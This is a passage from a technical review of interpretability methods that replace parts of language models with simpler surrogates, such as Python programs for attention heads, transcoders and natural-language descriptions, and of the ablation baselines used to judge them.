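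One of the two controls inserts programs from the wrong category, for example a program about position where a program about grammar fits best. Doing better than this control shows that the choice of pattern matters, but it is a weak test because, as with resampling ablation, wrong information can do more harm than no information.

Zero ablation is the more demanding control, and in TinyLlama the programs barely pass it, if they pass at all. Deleting the first quarter of the heads raises perplexity about as much as replacing them with programs, so the share recovered for those heads, measured against zero ablation, is close to zero. The perplexity result for TinyLlama therefore can't be evidence that the programs reproduce what the heads do. It is what one would expect if the best-fitting heads were mostly those that attend to the first token and add little.

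The question-answering results look better, though the samples were small. The models kept their accuracy on the six sets of reasoning questions with up to 30 to 40 percent of their heads replaced, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads. They used 200 questions from each set. If a model gets 60 percent right, its accuracy on that set is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, although comparing two versions of a model on the same questions is more precise.

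The larger problem is that multiple-choice accuracy also holds up when heads are deleted and nothing replaces them. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by how much attention they put on the first token, then deleted the highest-ranking ones, except in the first and last blocks, without retraining the model. The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of questions and perplexity on Wikipedia text, before and after the deletions.

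| Model | Heads deleted | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.7 → 20.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B lost about four points of accuracy, and its perplexity more than doubled. Accuracy rose slightly in some of Hayes and colleagues' models when they replaced a few heads, which they suggest "may be akin to a pruning effect".

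Idle heads probably don't account for all of the 30 to 40 percent, though. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 14 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and chose which heads to set to zero separately for each input. On average, they could remove about 12 percent of heads while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original. In Llama-3.2-3B, which Hayes and colleagues call Llama-3B, the figure was only about 8 percent. Damage to a model may lower accuracy more on MMLU than on the six sets of reasoning questions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they are consistent with the programs doing something useful in that model.

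Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found that attention to the first token is an unreliable sign that a head is idle. They could remove less than 5 percent of heads on average when they selected them by this criterion alone. The size of a head's output was a better guide in most models. Some heads that seem only to attend to the first token therefore do useful work, and a program that reproduces just the obvious part of their attention pattern would leave that work out.

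### Fixed patterns as a rival

A program might clearly beat deletion for a reason that has little to do with its rule. The head could need only a rough, unchanging pattern, such as "mostly the last few tokens". The control for this is to use the head's average attention pattern on every input. Calculating that average requires no explanation of the head, so a program that reads the text should do better. Hayes and colleagues did not run this comparison.

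Results from other models suggest that a head's average attention pattern would be a hard substitute to beat. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced attention patterns with their averages in BERT and two related models, each in two sizes. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its activations for each of six language tasks. Performance hardly fell, and sometimes rose, when they replaced half the heads, and it fell by an average of 8 percent when they replaced them all.

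For one of the models, RoBERTa-base, they also tried deleting all the heads:

| Task | Original | All heads use average patterns | All heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging grammar | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

On finding names, the average patterns recover over 90 percent of the performance lost by deletion. Programs written for these heads could therefore have looked excellent if compared only with zero ablation, even if they used nothing in the text. The figures somewhat overstate how well the averages work, because the classifier trains on the altered model and can adjust to it. Hassid and colleagues also found that better models lost more performance from the replacement, so newer language models may depend more on attention that varies with the text.

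*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) fixes a quarter of the heads at their average patterns in text-predicting models with 124 million and 1 billion weights, choosing heads whose patterns vary little. Perplexity rises by less than 1 percent. This figure is not directly comparable with the 16 percent for Python programs, because training continues after the heads are fixed, so the rest of the network can adapt to them. Hayes and colleagues leave the network's weights unchanged.

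Programs should do better than average attention patterns where a head has to find something in the text. A few lines of Python can look up where a phrase appeared before, which an average pattern cannot do because it is the same for every text. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) attributes most of the gap between fixed and text-dependent attention to induction heads, which fixed patterns cannot form. Comparing programs with averages on induction heads alone would be a good test of whether the programs capture something that depends on the text.

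### Patterns that the words don't explain

Some heads depend on the text in ways that a short program cannot easily reproduce, because a head can use the results of all earlier layers, while a program that receives only words has to recompute them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for inspecting attention heads, gives examples from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

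One head attends from a country to places outside it. When a sentence lists five cities as being in one country but one of them is foreign, the head attends from the country more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98 percent of the time. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the same head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", because an earlier head had read the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. A programmer who saw only words and attention patterns would have had little chance of finding the rule.

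Another head behaves like an induction head for rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream", because the two words rhyme. It then copies what is there, as an ordinary induction head does. The attention pattern is the harder part of such a head to explain, so replacing only the pattern would still be a serious test of understanding. The test would be much weaker for a head that has a simple pattern but transforms what it reads in a complicated way.

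A rule that seems right can also be slightly wrong. Haiku's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and one early head attends from the second token to the first. When Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, whereas the obvious program would apply the rule to all thousand years. The same head also links the pieces of long words and, at the end of a line, attends to the previous line break. The simple stories in TinyStories contain few years, so a program could match this head well on them without covering everything it does.

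### Retraining a network around a program

If inserting a program damages a network, researchers can train the network a little more until it works again. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, shows why good behaviour after such training can be misleading.

Somani began with a tiny transformer of about 8,000 weights and two tasks. In one task, the network has to close a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it, single or double, and in the other it has to close a square or curly bracket. Somani replaced the attention patterns of the relevant heads with programs that use only the identities and positions of tokens. He accepted a program only if the circuit containing it made the right choice on all 128 of the task's inputs, whereas Hayes and colleagues chose programs by overlap.

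After installing the programs, he retrained the network and then deleted the program heads to see whether the behaviour depended on them. Ordinary retraining restored the behaviour, but the network no longer needed the programs. In one run, the KL divergence was only 7.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, so the problem could not be seen in the outputs. Next he penalised the network for working when a program head was missing. Each program head then became important, but part of the mechanism moved to a later head. The behaviour depended on programs throughout only after he had penalised the network for working without the heads, singly or together, and had also replaced the new head with a program.

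These penalties stopped working in a larger network. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small, altered so that a computer could check parts of it with exact arithmetic, and tested it on 1,280 prompts about closing quotation marks. He scored only whether it preferred the correct one of two marks, so guessing would get 640 right. He replaced two heads, 7.11 and 9.0, with programs. After much retraining, the network answered every prompt correctly, but deleting both program heads at once changed none of its answers.

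Somani then checked whether the retraining had created this bypass and found that it mostly had not. When he deleted the two original heads from the unmodified network, it still got 1,256 of the prompts right. Another route through the network could already do nearly the whole task, and retraining only had to extend it to the remaining 24 prompts.

Before any retraining, the network with the programs made 23 errors and got 1,257 right, one more than it got right with the heads deleted. Because the network did nearly as well with nothing in place of the heads, the high score does not show that the programs worked well. Hayes and colleagues do not retrain their models, so the models cannot learn a new way around the programs, but an existing backup route would inflate their results in the same way.

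### Freezing everything else

Somani's solution was to train only the parameters inside the program heads and freeze the rest. The reason this prevents a new bypass is simple. Let h be what the program heads add to the stream, θ the parameters used to calculate h, and φ all the other parameters. The network's output on input x is then

F(x, φ, h(x, θ))

Deleting the program heads sets h to zero, which leaves F(x, φ, 0), an expression that doesn't contain θ. If training changes only θ, the network with the heads deleted must behave exactly as it did before training, and any improvement must come through the program heads.

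Somani tried three versions of this, which differed in how many parameters could change. The most restricted version allowed only two numbers to change, one scaling factor for each head's output, and still got all 1,280 prompts right. The least restricted also allowed changes to the weights that determine what the heads read and write. It too got every prompt right, and it had the lowest perplexity of the three, so Somani kept it. Its perplexity on OpenWebText was 25.57, up from 24.67 before he installed the programs. In all three versions, deleting the program heads lowered the score back to 1,256, as it should if the argument is correct.

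The two-number result is more persuasive evidence for the programs, because training only two scaling factors leaves little room to add a different method. But even with freezing, the old route remains, and the network needs the programs for only 24 of the 1,280 prompts.

Somani's final claim concerns a small circuit cut out of the network, with every other connection set to zero. The circuit has three connections: from the token embeddings to the first feedforward layer, from there to the program in head 7.11, and from that head to the output. Head 9.0 was unnecessary. The circuit answers all 1,280 prompts correctly, and deleting any of its connections makes it fail on 640 of them. Somani also proved that its answers stay the same if every number in the final residual stream shifts by up to 0.01. These proofs cover only the listed prompts, and he reports that the circuit fails on an input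 outside the list. They also concern a network that he rebuilt, so, as he says, they do not show that the original attention heads follow the program.

### Three connections or all 144 heads

To close a bracket, the network again has to find the opening mark and copy its type, but the smallest bracket circuit that Somani found to be exact used 340 connections and all 144 attention heads. The algorithm is no harder for brackets, so he concludes that the difference in circuit size comes from how the trained network spreads the two behaviours across its parts.

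The counts of 3 and 340 connections come from different procedures, so the contrast is less striking than it sounds. Somani found the 340-connection bracket circuit by searching the trained network for connections he could delete. The same search for quotation marks produced a circuit of 17 connections, which got 511 of 512 new prompts right. He reached three connections only after installing and adjusting the programs.

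Requiring a perfect score also makes the bracket circuit larger. Earlier searches found sparser circuits that got 247 and then 255 of 256 new prompts right. For the last search, Somani ranked candidate circuits first by how safely they got their most difficult prompt right and then by size, which probably favoured larger ones. A circuit with all 144 heads may therefore contain a much smaller one that gets almost every prompt right, along with many heads that each help on a few difficult prompts.

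A like-for-like comparison would require building a bracket circuit with programs and frozen parameters, as Somani did for quotation marks. He planned this for later work, so it isn't known whether three connections would be enough for brackets too.

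## Sparse substitutes and written descriptions in place of feedforward layers

Feedforward layers are harder to describe than attention heads. An attention pattern is a table that a person can inspect, and some heads follow a rule that fits in a few lines of Python. A feedforward layer turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length using thousands of neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually replace the layer with units that might be easier to describe, then try to describe those units.

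### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x, such as the residual stream at one position, and tries to reproduce it using only a few latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it as

z = TopK(W<sub>enc</sub>(x − b<sub>pre</sub>))

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub> z + b<sub>pre</sub>

Each row of W<sub>enc</sub> is a direction that one latent responds to. TopK keeps the k largest responses and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is what one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it is active, and b<sub>pre</sub> is a constant. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂.

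A transcoder has the same parts but a different target. It reads the input of a feedforward layer and predicts the layer's output, so it can take the layer's place. Paulo and Belrose use the form

f(x) = W<sub>2</sub> TopK(W<sub>1</sub>x + b<sub>1</sub>) + W<sub>skip</sub>x + b<sub>2</sub>

Here W<sub>1</sub> determines which latents are active and W<sub>2</sub> turns them into an output. They added the term W<sub>skip</sub>x to compute whatever part of the layer's output a single matrix can produce. This made the transcoder more accurate without lowering the latents' interpretability scores. But in the small model they studied, W<sub>skip</sub> contains about 590,000 weights, and no latent's description covers any of them.

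*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that an autoencoder with unreadable latents would satisfy its training objective equally well. In practice, many latents respond to recognisable things, which is why people use them. But a researcher who only trains the transcoder has replaced a few thousand unexplained neurons with tens of thousands of unexplained latents.

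### Loss expressed as equivalent training

Inserting the sparse layer makes the network somewhat worse even before anyone describes a latent. In 2024 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. Running GPT-4 on the autoencoder's reconstruction avoided 98.2 percent of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the residual stream. They put this figure in a footnote because even a poor reconstruction scores well against that baseline.

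They preferred to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model with the same loss as the altered one. This was 10 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4, so the same experiment can score 98 percent or 10 percent depending on the measure.

The two figures differ so much because loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly towards the end. For example, a small model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) reached a loss of 3.02 nats after 8 percent of its training, 2.84 after 27 percent and 2.72 after 82 percent, and finished at 2.71.

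Equivalent training is a useful correction to zero ablation, but it makes a small increase in loss look dramatic, especially when the model's training continued long after progress had slowed. It also suggests that the altered network behaves like an early version of itself, though the two may have only their average loss in common.

### Replacing every feedforward layer at once

The GPT-4 experiment altered the network at a single point. Anthropic's researchers went further in 2025 and replaced all the feedforward layers of a model together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. If a<sup>m</sup> lists the activations of the latents that read at layer m, the substitute for the output of feedforward layer n is

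ŷ<sup>n</sup> = Σ<sub>m≤n</sub> W<sup>m→n</sup> a<sup>m</sup>

where W<sup>m→n</sup> contains what the latents at layer m write to layer n. The attention layers run as usual. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model.

Their largest version for an 18-layer language model had 10 million latents. Its most probable next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of prompts. To leave out easy cases, they tested only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The replacement model therefore got half of the test tokens wrong. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives about 50 percent as the figure for full replacement.

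For most of their research, Ameisen and colleagues used a second version that matches the original exactly. This local replacement model works for one prompt at a time. They fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at the values they had in the original network. They then add an error term to each substitute at each position:

y = ŷ + (y − ŷ)

The transcoder's prediction plus the remainder always equals the original layer's output y, whatever the transcoder predicts. Redwood Research used the same identity to test its formulas, but took the remainder from a different input. The local replacement model takes the remainder from the same prompt, so it would match the original exactly even if every latent were useless. The match is therefore no evidence that the latents are useful.

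A better measure is how much of the influence on the model's output comes from the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues traced this influence back through the latents. For one example prompt, 61 percent of the influence in the cross-layer version led back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37 percent led back to the words of the same prompt. The cross-layer version also did better on average over many prompts. But when the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the influences from the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

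They also made the same small change to the activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew from layer to layer. This test gives stronger evidence about mechanism than an exact match on the unaltered prompt, because the error terms stay constant when the activations change.

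Writing to many layers is useful, but it may let a cross-layer transcoder skip steps that the original network performs. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into latents at the first layer. Latents for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced each other over several layers, which the cross-layer transcoder left out. If the original network does work through those steps, the shorter account is easier to read but wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* adds that the usual penalties for having many active latents can encourage such shortcuts.

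Full replacement has also partly worked in an image generator. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 feedforward layers of FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders, without error terms. The images keep their composition, object placement and general style, but lose textures, small objects and sharp edges. The attention layers are still the original ones, so they may be partly responsible for preserving the composition.

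### Taking the weights apart

A transcoder is a new layer trained to imitate an old one, so its parts need not correspond to anything in the original. Braun and colleagues, whose work comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, instead take apart the weights the network already has. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W = Σ<sub>c</sub> u<sub>c</sub>v<sub>c</sub>ᵀ + Δ

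Each piece u<sub>c</sub>v<sub>c</sub>ᵀ responds to one direction, v<sub>c</sub>, in its input and writes one direction, u<sub>c</sub>, to its output. Δ is what the pieces don't cover. A separate network estimates how much each piece matters at each position in the text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The surrogate is the original network with the unimportant pieces removed.

They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, including its attention layers. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and 205 of them mattered at a typical position. The table shows the loss when they kept different pieces and left out Δ.

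| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82 percent result shows little, because keeping all the pieces nearly restores the original weights. Only the last two rows test the claim that a few pieces are enough, and they correspond to perplexity increases of about 26 and 36 percent.

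Braun and colleagues compare their results favourably with the GPT-4 autoencoder's 10 percent because they took apart a whole model rather than one layer. The comparison is loose because their model is far smaller than GPT-4, and they trained the pieces to preserve the network's output, while the autoencoder was trained only to reproduce activations. They also looked up the point in the model's training that had the same loss, whereas Gao and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train a comparable model.

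The training included an adversary similar to the one the causal scrubbing team had wanted. If a piece is unimportant, removing it partly or completely, along with any combination of other unimportant pieces, should do little harm. The adversary searches for the combination that does the most harm. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original network was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the predictions no longer resembled the original network's. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search wouldn't be desirable, but the claim that these pieces don't matter clearly has limits.

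They also replaced all four feedforward layers with transcoders, which gave a higher loss than their own method for the same number of active units. Most of that difference came from the training objective. When they trained and tested the methods on the same objectives, their method no longer did better in every comparison, although the transcoders did worse than their method on objectives the transcoders hadn't been trained for.

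### Whether the latents belong to the network

A substitute that needs much less compute competes with transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept the 32 to 128 most active neurons in each feedforward layer and set the rest to zero. This worked badly on its own, and in Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, it approximated the layer's output less accurately than the average output would have. They then trained one matrix per layer to correct the approximation.

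The corrected neurons were still worse than transcoders at reproducing each layer's output. But they kept the network's predictions closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence, and the same was true in the other models tested. A substitute can therefore reproduce a layer's output more accurately yet change the network's predictions more. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.

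Some of the neurons' advantage may come from how the correcting matrices were trained. They were trained partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas a standard transcoder, as the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* defines it, is trained only to reproduce the layer's output.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results on the latents are more convincing. Some latents closely match a single neuron in both what they respond to and what they output. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these accounted for 58 to 83 percent of all latent activity. The remaining latents depended heavily on the transcoder's random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in those weights. In pairs with about a million latents each, only about 22,000 latents in one transcoder had a close match in the other, and about half of those were copies of neurons. In one of the two training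 setups, many of the other latents had barely moved from their random starting directions.

If a latent would not appear in a second training run, a correct description of it may describe the transcoder rather than the network. Transcoder latents can still be easier to describe than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. They picked the best unit for each phrase and checked what activated it most strongly. It was the right phrase for 76 percent of the transcoder latents and almost none of the neurons. They are unsure whether the original model represents these phrases separately.

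### Predicting a latent from one sentence

OpenAI introduced the idea of testing a description of a neuron by using it to predict the neuron's activity. In 2023 it used GPT-4 to write descriptions of individual neurons in GPT-2. A model then read only the description and some text, and estimated how active the neuron would be at each token. The closer the estimates were to the real activity, the higher the description scored.

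Gao and colleagues later showed that a description can get a high score even when it is too broad. One unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well because it covered every case where the unit was active, although it also covered many where the unit was not. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers had already warned that the score cannot be used to distinguish what a unit responds to from something that merely tends to accompany it.

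Paulo and Belrose put such estimates back into the network, for a whole layer at once. They worked on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, with the transcoder of 32,768 latents described earlier. For each piece of test text they did the following:

1. Give Llama 3 8B, an open language model, the one-sentence description of a latent together with the text, and ask how well the last token fits the description on a scale from 0 to 9.
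2. Average the ten possible answers, weighted by the probability that Llama assigns to each.
3. Adjust this average so that the latent is active about as often, and as strongly, as it really is.
4. After doing this for every latent, keep the 32 highest values and set the others to zero.
5. Use these values in place of the real ones in the second half of the transcoder, and let Pythia predict the next token.

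Llama had to answer a separate question about each latent for every piece of text, so 10,000 pieces required about 328 million answers. All the answers for one piece of text were used to predict a single token.

The results, expressed as equivalent training, were:

| What replaces the sixth feedforward layer | Pythia's loss matches a version trained on |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% of the data |
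| Transcoder with all latents estimated from descriptions | 10–15% of the data |
| Nothing (output set to zero) | About the same |
| Estimates without the adjustment in step 3 | Almost no data |

These figures are rough because Pythia's loss on the test text did not fall steadily during training. The first row shows how much performance was lost before any written descriptions were used. The second and third rows show that, measured against zero ablation, the descriptions recovered almost nothing. Estimating only some of the latents and leaving the others unchanged didn't help much. When Paulo and Belrose chose the latents at random, using the estimates did more damage than switching those latents off. When they chose the best-described latents first, it did slightly less.

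An autoencoder on the residual stream at the same layer gave similar results, though its baseline was worse. Inserting it with its real activations already reduced Pythia's performance to the level reached after about 10 percent of its training data.

Paulo and Belrose's test was stricter than most because it measured how much the loss changed on each piece of text and ignored the direction, so a lucky improvement counted as damage. The score of the copy suppression account of GPT-2's head 10.7 also fell by nearly half under a similar measure. But Paulo and Belrose measured the zeroed layer in the same way, so the strictness doesn't explain why the descriptions failed to beat it.

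### Why 99 percent is not enough

The main cause is that only 32 latents are active at any position, while 32,736 are inactive. Specificity is the share of inactive latents that the estimates correctly identify as inactive. At 99 percent specificity, the estimates wrongly mark 327 latents as active, about ten times the number that really are. The table repeats this calculation for several levels of specificity, under the generous assumption that the estimates also find all 32 active latents.

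| Specificity | Latents wrongly called active | Share of "active" calls that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

Paulo and Belrose measured a specificity of around 80 percent. Keeping only the 32 highest estimates limits the number of active latents but doesn't ensure that they are the right ones, which have to outrank thousands of false positives.

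The same descriptions can score reasonably well in an ordinary test. Paulo and Belrose scored each description on 100 texts where the latent was active and 100 where it was not. At 80 percent specificity, a description that identified all the active cases would also produce 20 false alarms, so 83 percent of its predictions of activity would be correct. Inside the network, inactive latents outnumber active ones by about a thousand to one, so with the same accuracy rates only 0.5 percent of those predictions would be correct.

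A description like "words related to law" might be true of every text that activates a latent and still be nearly useless here, because it is also true of many texts that don't activate it. It might also fit dozens of other latents equally well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, therefore recommends testing a description on fresh contrasting examples and checking that it distinguishes a latent from its neighbours. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing descriptions from pairs of very similar latents, which would force the writer to say how they differ.

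The descriptions may not account for all of the errors. Llama 3 8B is a fairly small model, and it may have misjudged texts that a careful person with the same descriptions would have got right. Giving the descriptions to a much stronger model would help settle this. But any reader would need to be right about inactive latents 99.9 percent of the time just to make as many correct "active" calls as false ones.

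### What the calibration adds

The adjustment in step 3 rescued the experiment from complete failure, so it is worth asking what information it brings in. Paulo and Belrose call it quantile normalisation. For each latent, let F<sub>est</sub>(a) be the share of Llama's estimates that are at or below a, and let F<sub>real</sub> be the same thing for the latent's real activations. The adjusted estimate is

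a′ = F<sub>real</sub><sup>−1</sup>(F<sub>est</sub>(a))

The adjustment replaces the highest estimate with the highest real value, the second-highest estimate with the second-highest real value, and so on. An average latent is active at about one token in a thousand, so the adjustment turns all but the top 0.1 percent of estimates into zeros. This removes most of the false positives, but it also removes many correct detections that did not rank near the top.

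The estimates are ordered using the descriptions, but scaled to match how often and how strongly the latent is active in the transcoder. So the surrogate that matched the zeroed layer was already using information that wasn't in the descriptions.

The procedure also needs a lot of data. Paulo and Belrose took the real distribution from 10 million tokens, which are easy to collect, but could get only 10,000 estimates per latent. If a latent is active once in a thousand tokens, about ten of the 10,000 estimates should stay above zero, and the cut-off depends on those ten. With 1,000 estimates, it depends on about one, and the results were much worse.

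Paulo and Belrose therefore tried an idealised version, in which the target was the latent's real activity on the test texts themselves. The loss improved significantly, and the descriptions now did better than zeroing the layer. They expect ordinary calibration to approach this result with about 100,000 estimates per latent, but that would take more than three billion answers from Llama.

This is the best evidence that the descriptions contain something useful, although the idealised version uses part of the answer. It matches the estimates to the exact number of test texts that activate each latent. If none do, every estimate for that latent becomes zero, regardless of its description. A good control would shuffle the descriptions among the latents and calibrate the estimates in the same way. Any advantage that remained after shuffling would come from the calibration alone.

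### A new description for every activation

A one-sentence description of a latent has to cover every text in which that latent is active. Later work avoids this by writing a new description for each set of activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. The first receives the activations h from one layer at one position and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second reads only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct h. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction ĥ is close to h.

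They report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many texts. This measure is a share recovered with mean ablation as the baseline, but it measures error in the activations rather than in the model's predictions. On three of Anthropic's Claude models, the pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training.

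That is far more than one-sentence descriptions achieved, but the tasks are very different. Llama had to work out from the text whether a latent would be active. Here the writer receives the activations, so someone has to run the original network first. The method shows that English can carry much of the information in an activation, but it doesn't supply a rule for computing the activation without the network.

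The descriptions could also be a code that carries information through odd word choices rather than through what the sentences mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

The descriptions are meaningful, but they often contain false claims, and training did not make these rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim generally hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one. But losing a false claim on a related subject hurt it more than losing a false claim on an unrelated subject. The reconstructing model can still infer from the wrong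 chronicle's name that the passage is about Korean history.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description only has to identify an activation for the reconstruction to succeed, and it can do that while being wrong about what the activation does. The strongest reply is that editing a description can change the model's behaviour. At the end of a line of poetry about grabbing a carrot, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The next line then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but say they don't settle whether the activation is, for example, a belief or just a leaning towards a certain output.

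*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the descriptions are useful as well as accurate enough to reconstruct activations from. Qwen3-8B, an open language model, was prompted to identify a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. It usually did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The descriptions had made explicit some information that was in the activations but that the model could not readily state when given the text.

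A short final stage of training reduced the false claims. In this stage, a second language model checked the descriptions against the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones, which made the checkable claims considerably more accurate. Using the same rewards throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, which also avoided false claims.

Over the first 100 rounds of training, scores rose on every test. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less helpful for dating books and mentioned fewer plausible methods when the model was solving mathematics problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may lose details useful to a reader in favor of details that help reconstruction more. In the extreme case, the writer could copy out the original text. A second copy of the network could then recompute the activations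 from that text, even though it would not explain them.

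## Simplified attention on unfamiliar inputs

Most of the surrogates so far were tested only on inputs like those used to build them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified the attention of small transformers, checked how closely the simplified networks matched the originals on familiar data, and then ran both on a new kind of data.

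### Nested brackets

The main experiments use strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] { } )", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. A two-layer transformer reads each string from left to right and predicts the next symbol. The hard part is predicting a closing bracket, which has to match the most recent unclosed bracket.

After training, there were three kinds of held-out string:

- **Seen structures.** The order of opening and closing brackets occurred in training, but with other bracket types. "( [ ] )" and "{ }" have the same structure.
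- **Unseen structures.** The order itself is new.
- **Greater depth.** The brackets nest more than 10 deep.

A network can identify the correct closing bracket in two stages. It first computes how deeply nested each position is, then looks back for the latest opening bracket at the current depth. After "( [ ] { }", for instance, the depth is 1. The "[" and the "{" opened at depth 2 and the "(" at depth 1, so the next closing bracket must be ")". Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer, which carries out the second stage.

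### Three simplifications

Two of the simplifications change the keys and queries, which changes the scores q<sub>i</sub>·k<sub>j</sub> that measure how well each query matches each key. The other changes the attention pattern itself.

The first projects the keys and queries onto the few directions in which they vary most. If P is the projection, the score becomes (Pq<sub>i</sub>)·(Pk<sub>j</sub>). When keys and queries share the same directions, the change in the score is exactly

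q<sub>i</sub>·k<sub>j</sub> − (Pq<sub>i</sub>)·(Pk<sub>j</sub>) = (q<sub>i</sub> − Pq<sub>i</sub>)·(k<sub>j</sub> − Pk<sub>j</sub>)

The right-hand side contains only the discarded parts. Choosing the directions from familiar data keeps these parts small there, but they can be large on other data.

The second simplification sorts the keys and queries into clusters and replaces each one with the centre of its cluster. If the clusters come from shallower strings, a bracket at depth 12 has no cluster of its own, so the method replaces its key and query with the nearest existing centres.

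The third puts all the attention on the position with the highest score. In the table, the string so far is "( [ ] [ ]", so the right answer is ")". The attention weights from the last position are invented.

| | ( | [ | ] | [ | ] | Original collects mostly | One-position version collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused attention | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | "(" | "(" |
| Spread attention | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | "[" | "(" |

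In the first row, the simplification changes almost nothing. In the second, the correct position still has the highest weight, but the two square brackets together outweigh it, so the original network may wrongly predict "]", while the one-position version gets the answer right.

### Worse and better than the original

With the keys and queries reduced to four dimensions, the simplified network's predictions on familiar structures were almost identical to the original's. On new structures the predictions differed, and in some cases the simplified network failed where the original was correct. Errors on the deeper strings involved attention to opening brackets at the wrong depth, which was more common in the simplified network.

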